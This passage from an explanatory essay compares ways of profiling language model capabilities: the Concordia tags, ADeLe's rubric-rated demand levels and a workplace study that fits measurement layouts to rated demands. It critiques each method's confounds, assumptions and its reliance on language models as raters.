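The successor contest dealt with the selection problem. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes language model agents that negotiate, haggle and organise strikes in text. Every team wrote its own code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Before anyone competed, the organisers tagged each of the five substrates with the abilities they expected it to require. Most tags were associated with lower scores. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected performance by 10 to 20 percentage points.

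Smith and colleagues then fitted measurement layouts that treated the tags, the substrates and the agents' roles as demands. The best agents differed from a simple "rational agent" baseline mainly in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Layouts, linear regression and XGBoost all predicted scores significantly better than a constant did.

Although the tags were fixed in advance, they are still confounded with the substrates. The organisers list persuasion for every substrate except Haggling, in which merchants bargain over prices. If each scenario inherits its substrate's tags, "requires persuasion" means the same as "is not Haggling", and the ability that distinguishes the best agents may be something else the other four games have in common. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all belong to a single substrate, about friends choosing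 a pub, so their effects can't be told apart either. There are eight tags and only five substrates. Separating the tags would take games that differ only in, for example, whether they require persuasion, much as the Animal-AI tests compare a transparent wall with an opaque one.

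## How does it compare with rating tasks against a rubric?

The Melting Pot and Concordia organisers marked only whether a scenario made a particular demand, whereas a rubric records how much of an ability a task requires. Experts write a scale for the ability, describing each level, and a person or a language model reads each task and assigns it a level.

The most direct alternative to measurement layouts is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates tasks against a rubric. Lexin Zhou and colleagues built it and describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026. John Burden, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo worked on both methods.

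### How ADeLe profiles a language model

ADeLe has 18 scales, which run from 0 (the task doesn't need this) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to already appear in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. A separate value, unguessability, is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

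Three example questions illustrate each level of each scale. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and produced 289,944 ratings.

According to the paper's supplement, a question is at level *l* if a sample of 10^*l* people has more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. If people answer independently, about 26% of them can answer a level 1 question, 3% a level 2 question and 0.3% a level 3 question.

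To measure one ability, an analyst would use questions that require only that ability, but existing benchmarks contain few of them. Covering every combination of levels across the scales would take about 600 trillion questions. Zhou and colleagues instead select questions for each level of each scale. At level 3 of natural science, for example, they keep the questions rated 3 on natural science and no higher than 3 on anything else. They then find the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve to these rates. The model's ability is the area under the curve, which is usually about equal to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had a natural science ability of 4.3.

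### One reasoning problem, two kinds of demand

Suppose that all admirals are bakers, some bakers are cyclists, no cyclists are dentists, and all dentists are early risers. Nothing follows about admirals and early risers, since the bakers who cycle may not include any admirals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a problem of this form might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

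An analyst building a measurement layout could count the premises instead. This problem has four, so its demand is 4, and a model's capability would be the number of premises at which it solves half of such problems. Burden and colleagues describe memory the same way, with the number of objects to remember as the demand.

If every premise used "all", the problem would still have four premises, but the answer would be obvious, because all admirals would have to be early risers. Counting premises gives both versions the same demand, whereas a rater would almost certainly rate the "all" version lower. The analyst could fix the layout by adding a feature for "some" or "no", or for whether any conclusion follows, but would have to think of that feature first.

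Counting works better for long chains, because it separates a chain of 10 "all" statements from a chain of 20, while a rater with only six levels might give both the same rating. ADeLe would probably record most of that difference under volume. Zhou and colleagues explain that putting ten simple sums in one exercise leaves the quantitative reasoning demand unchanged but makes a mistake more likely. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right about 60% of the time.

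A count is also exact, and anybody can check it. Ratings vary with the rater, though in this case not by much. Five people rated a sample of the questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 across the 18 scales, on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with these.

In a measurement layout, a reasoning capability measured in premises can't be compared with a memory capability measured in objects. ADeLe defines all its levels by the share of people who could answer, so a 4 in reasoning and a 4 in natural science are supposed to be equally rare. If they are, it makes sense to call a model better at science than at reasoning. But the rater infers each level from the question and the rubric's descriptions, without checking how many people could really answer.

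### Estimating abilities together or one at a time

A layout estimates all the capabilities jointly from every result, whereas ADeLe estimates each ability separately from its own subset of the questions. For natural science, that subset contained 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

Slicing doesn't remove all the other demands. Suppose a model's capability is 5 in natural science and 3 in logical reasoning, and that success requires both, as in a layout that multiplies its parts. The model succeeds on 73% of level 4 science questions that require no reasoning, but on only 20% of those that also demand reasoning at level 4. Both kinds belong in the slice, since neither demands more reasoning than science. The success rate at level 4, and therefore the measured science ability, depends on how many of each kind the benchmarks contain.

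Zhou and colleagues argue that their ability estimates don't depend on the mix of questions. If someone copied the 699 hardest science questions 500 times, Llama's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. This is right for copies, because copying doesn't change the other demands within a level, but adding new questions at the same science level that require harder reasoning would lower the estimate. They acknowledge in the supplement that slicing depends on the correlations between demands and may work poorly when questions are not pure.

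ADeLe's separate curves have advantages too. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether one ability can make up for another. Each curve has its own slope, which avoids the fixed slope that caused problems in both Animal-AI studies. A curve can also start below 100% success at level 0, which accounts for weak models that fail even easy questions because they don't follow instructions.

ADeLe also relies on an assumption at the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, so that every curve eventually falls, and give it as much weight as all the real levels together. The estimated ability of a model that rarely fails therefore depends partly on this point, much as a layout's estimate depends on where the prior ends.

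#### Forecasts for new tasks

A layout uses the same capabilities to explain results and to predict new ones. ADeLe explains results with an ability profile but predicts new ones with a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees. Zhou and colleagues trained the forest on the ratings and on one model's past results.

The team tested the forecasts on held-out tasks, and then on whole held-out benchmarks. This is a harder test than the random splits that Burden and colleagues used, and the forecasts did well. The table shows results for a version that used only six of the 19 ratings. Each figure is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

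| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| OpenAI o1 | 82% | 78% | 74% |

The full set of ratings did slightly better, but it isn't clear how much of this success comes from the cognitive scales. A random forest given only atypicality, volume and unguessability, which aren't cognitive abilities, was also fairly accurate.

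### New domains and unlisted features

In Animal-AI, the file that defines an arena already contains the reward's size and position, so measuring the demands takes almost no work. A law exam question has no such file, so somebody building a layout for it would need a theory of what makes legal questions hard and a way to measure each feature. Zhou and colleagues consider this dependence on experts the main obstacle to using such models widely. Writing 18 scales with 324 example questions also takes expert work, but only once, and a language model can then rate a new benchmark quickly. The first version of the scales covers only text, so robot or image tasks would require more scales.

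Researchers could build layouts with counted features for some language tasks. Tešić and colleagues say that layouts can profile language models, and Voudouris and colleagues sketch how one might vary the number of steps and the length of the numbers in arithmetic problems. Generated puzzles would be easy to start with, because the program that writes a puzzle can also record how many steps it takes. But the layouts fitted to language models so far seem to rely on judged demands, either the Concordia organisers' tags or rated levels.

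The methods also differ when a task has a feature that nobody listed. In a layout, the feature's effects go into the noise level or distort a capability estimate, as the green walls did for one of the simulated agents. A rater reads the whole question, so a rating can reflect anything the scale's wording covers, including the "some" in the admiral problem, but it will miss features outside that wording. The supplement gives the example of two similar phrasings of a question that lead a model to different answers, although both would typically get the same ratings.

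### Putting rated demands into a layout

Joint estimation doesn't require counted demands. Prunty and colleagues used demands rated with Zhou and colleagues' procedure and inferred the capabilities with a measurement layout. They wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI systems.

Prunty and colleagues wrote scales for 18 capabilities, grouped mainly into memory, control of one's own thinking, understanding of objects and space, and social abilities. On the scale for theory of mind, a Sudoku puzzle is level 0, and level 1 includes recognising that somebody cracking a coconut with a rock wants the food. Their list includes working memory, which Zhou and colleagues left out of ADeLe because they considered it uninformative for AI systems, although Prunty worked on both papers. Rubrics make it easy to rate a task for almost any ability, but they don't show which abilities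 a language model has.

The 19,535 items left after cleaning came from 22 existing text benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every item from 0 to 5 on 18 capabilities. The team dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings hardly agreed. The rank correlation was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one planned. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind.

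Several of these are low. Prunty and colleagues point out that, for each capability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This isn't much reassurance, because the figures for the two capabilities they dropped were 79% and 82%. Most items are at level 1 or 2, so two raters can easily be within one level of each other while disagreeing about which items are harder.

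The 16 capabilities still overlapped too much to estimate separately, since an item that demands a lot of one usually demands a lot of others. The team merged those whose ratings rose and fell together, which left eight dimensions. One of them, "information integration and control", averages the ratings for working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, and perception and pattern recognition. The correlation between raters was only 0.39 to 0.44 for each of those four.

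#### The model

The layout turns each rated level into a difficulty, e^level, and compares it with the capability on the same scale:

margin = log(capability / difficulty) = log(capability) − level

An item at level 3 has a difficulty of about 20. A system with a capability of 55 has a margin of log(55/20), or about 1. The published profiles give the logarithm of each capability, which is 4 here, so the margin is again a capability minus a demand (4 − 3). The layout then combines the margins using the soft-minimum formula described earlier. The prior for each log-capability is normal, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.8.

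The layout has no noise term and no allowance for guessing, although a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. It also has nothing like ADeLe's atypicality or volume, so if an item is hard because it is long, or easy because the model saw it in training, the effect ends up in the estimates of the eight capabilities.

#### What the constraints cost

Prunty and colleagues fixed every dimension's weight, or discrimination, at one. They also gave all the dimensions the same slope, so moving up a level has the same effect on each. They explain that with a single agent, a steeper slope can't be distinguished from a greater capability.

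This seems too strong, because one agent's results can in principle determine both when the items span several levels. In practice, separating them may be hard for some dimensions, such as language, where 97% of the items are at level 1 or 2.

The baseline α is a more serious problem, because a change in it can offset a change in the overall level of the capabilities. The team tested three ways of handling this on its 20 simulated systems. When each system had its own baseline, the estimates recovered the shape of each profile well (a correlation of 0.92 between estimated and true values) but barely recovered its overall level (0.12). When all the systems shared one baseline, the correlation for shape stayed at 0.92 and the one for level rose to 0.98, which was as good as knowing the baseline in advance.

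The team therefore fitted all the real systems together with a shared baseline, so a system's overall level has meaning only relative to the others in the same fit. Prunty and colleagues warn against comparing levels from separate fits, because adding or removing a system may move the baseline. This approach loses part of the appeal of layouts, since Burden and colleagues could profile one agent without any others. The shape of a profile, however, doesn't depend on the baseline.

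The simulation also favored the shared baseline, because all 20 simulated systems had the same baseline. Real systems' baselines might differ, for example if one system often loses marks by giving answers in the wrong format. With a shared baseline, that difference would look like a difference in capability.

### Six systems profiled

The table shows the estimated log-capabilities of the six systems, ordered by the share of items each answered correctly.

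| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 73% | 68% | 62% | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 5.73 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 2.59 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 2.22 | 4.93 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 4.19 | 2.21 | 2.91 |
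| Episodic memory (events) | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.05 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.19 | 1.58 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that all six systems have a similar profile, strong on facts, language and social understanding and weak on planning and reasoning about objects. Their other main conclusion is that the two Gemini 3 models stand out more in planning and control than in knowledge. This is well supported for planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly two units ahead of any other system. The support is weaker for information integration and control, where GPT-5-nano's score of 4.19 has a standard deviation of 0.51, so its distance from the Gemini 3 models could be mostly chance.

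The similar shape is harder to interpret, because the team doesn't assume that a given level is equally demanding on different scales. If the semantic memory scale put every item one level too high, every system's semantic memory would come out one unit too high, and the six profiles would share a peak that came from the scale. It is therefore safer to compare systems within a row than to compare rows.

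The semantic memory estimates also look odd. Five of the six are above 5.7, but no item in the battery has a demand of 5, and only 7% have a demand of 4. The prior gave a value that high a chance of about 1 in 3,000, so the results must have moved the estimates far from it. These systems may know nearly everything the items ask, or the rated demand may have little to do with whether they succeed. With a fixed slope, the layout can represent an irrelevant scale only by making the capability so high that the demand never matters. Letting the slope vary would help to distinguish a strong memory from an irrelevant scale.

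Object permanence raises the opposite puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest items correctly but has by far the highest estimate, 1.58 against 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The soft minimum may be responsible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's very low estimate for instrumental reasoning (−0.51) already accounts for many of its failures, leaving fewer to attribute to poor object permanence. The uncertainty ranges don't reflect this, since the standard deviation of the object permanence estimates averages only about 0.15.

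The simulation showed that the method can recover moderate capabilities, but it provides little evidence about the most striking estimates, which are extreme. The simulated systems' true log-capabilities all lay between 1.08 and 4.60, while 18 of the 48 estimates for real systems fall outside that range, including most of those for semantic memory and object permanence. The sampler's checks were also slightly worse than usually recommended, with R-hat up to 1.013 and effective sample sizes as low as 348, though this matters much less than the other problems.

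#### From profiles to jobs

To connect the profiles to real work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six kinds of job and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important of 18 activities, such as building rapport or checking. They then picked five capabilities essential to each chosen activity and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its log-capabilities, weighted by these points.

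Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems barely changed between activities. The employees gave most weight to planning, knowledge, memory and language for almost every activity, so the activities had similar requirements. A mismatch between the scales doesn't affect the ranking of systems for one activity, since a scale with inflated scores raises every system's score equally. It can change the ranking of activities, because an activity that relies heavily on semantic memory will look suited to AI if scores on that scale are inflated.

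The survey measured how important each capability is to a job, but a measurement layout needs the level of capability the job demands. Language may be essential to a receptionist's job, for example, even if every system exceeds the level required. The suitability score therefore cannot predict whether a system will succeed, and the team presents it as a way to choose what to pilot. Rating the work on the same scales would make such predictions possible, but few workplaces have recorded tasks to rate. The profiles also describe models without tools, and a system with a tool that tracks hidden objects may not need much object permanence of its own.

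### A language model as the judge

Both ADeLe and the workplace study use a language model to judge how demanding the items are, and then test language models on those items. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that this may look circular, but reply that the rater has a different role from the systems under test. It applies a rubric that records the judgement of human experts, and other studies have found that language models can do this about as reliably as people.

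The reply addresses the simplest version of the worry, because the rater assigns levels without using the pass or fail results. The demands therefore don't simply restate which items the systems failed, as difficulties do in item response theory. But the same model sometimes served as both rater and test subject. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two raters and one of the six systems profiled, and GPT-4o rated the ADeLe questions and was among the models tested on them.

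Suppose a story contains a trap that language models tend to miss. A rater that misses it will give the item a low level, the tested systems will fail, and the layout will lower its estimate of an unrelated capability. A rater might also give high levels to whatever confuses language models. The forecasts would then be accurate, but labels such as "working memory" or "planning" would mean very little.

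For this reason, accurate forecasts can't answer the objection, although Zhou and colleagues count predictive power in favour of a rubric. Their results contain a faint hint of the problem. Of the six OpenAI models they tested, GPT-4o was the easiest to predict from its own ratings on familiar tasks. Many other things could explain this, including the kind of questions each model gets wrong.

Agreement with people is better evidence than agreement between language models, which can make the same mistakes. ADeLe has some agreement with five human raters. The workplace study used different scales and compared GPT-4o's ratings with Gemini 3 Flash's. Zhou and colleagues repeated their ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, which reduces the dependence on one rater, but these models can also share mistakes. In the workplace study, refitting the layout with GPT-4o's ratings alone would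 at least show whether Gemini 3 Flash's top score in information integration and control depends on its own ratings.

Counted features could be used to check the ratings without a language model. The workplace battery contains 1,563 items from StepGame, a set of spatial puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. If the ratings are valid, the rated level for spatial reasoning should rise with the number of steps in the puzzle.
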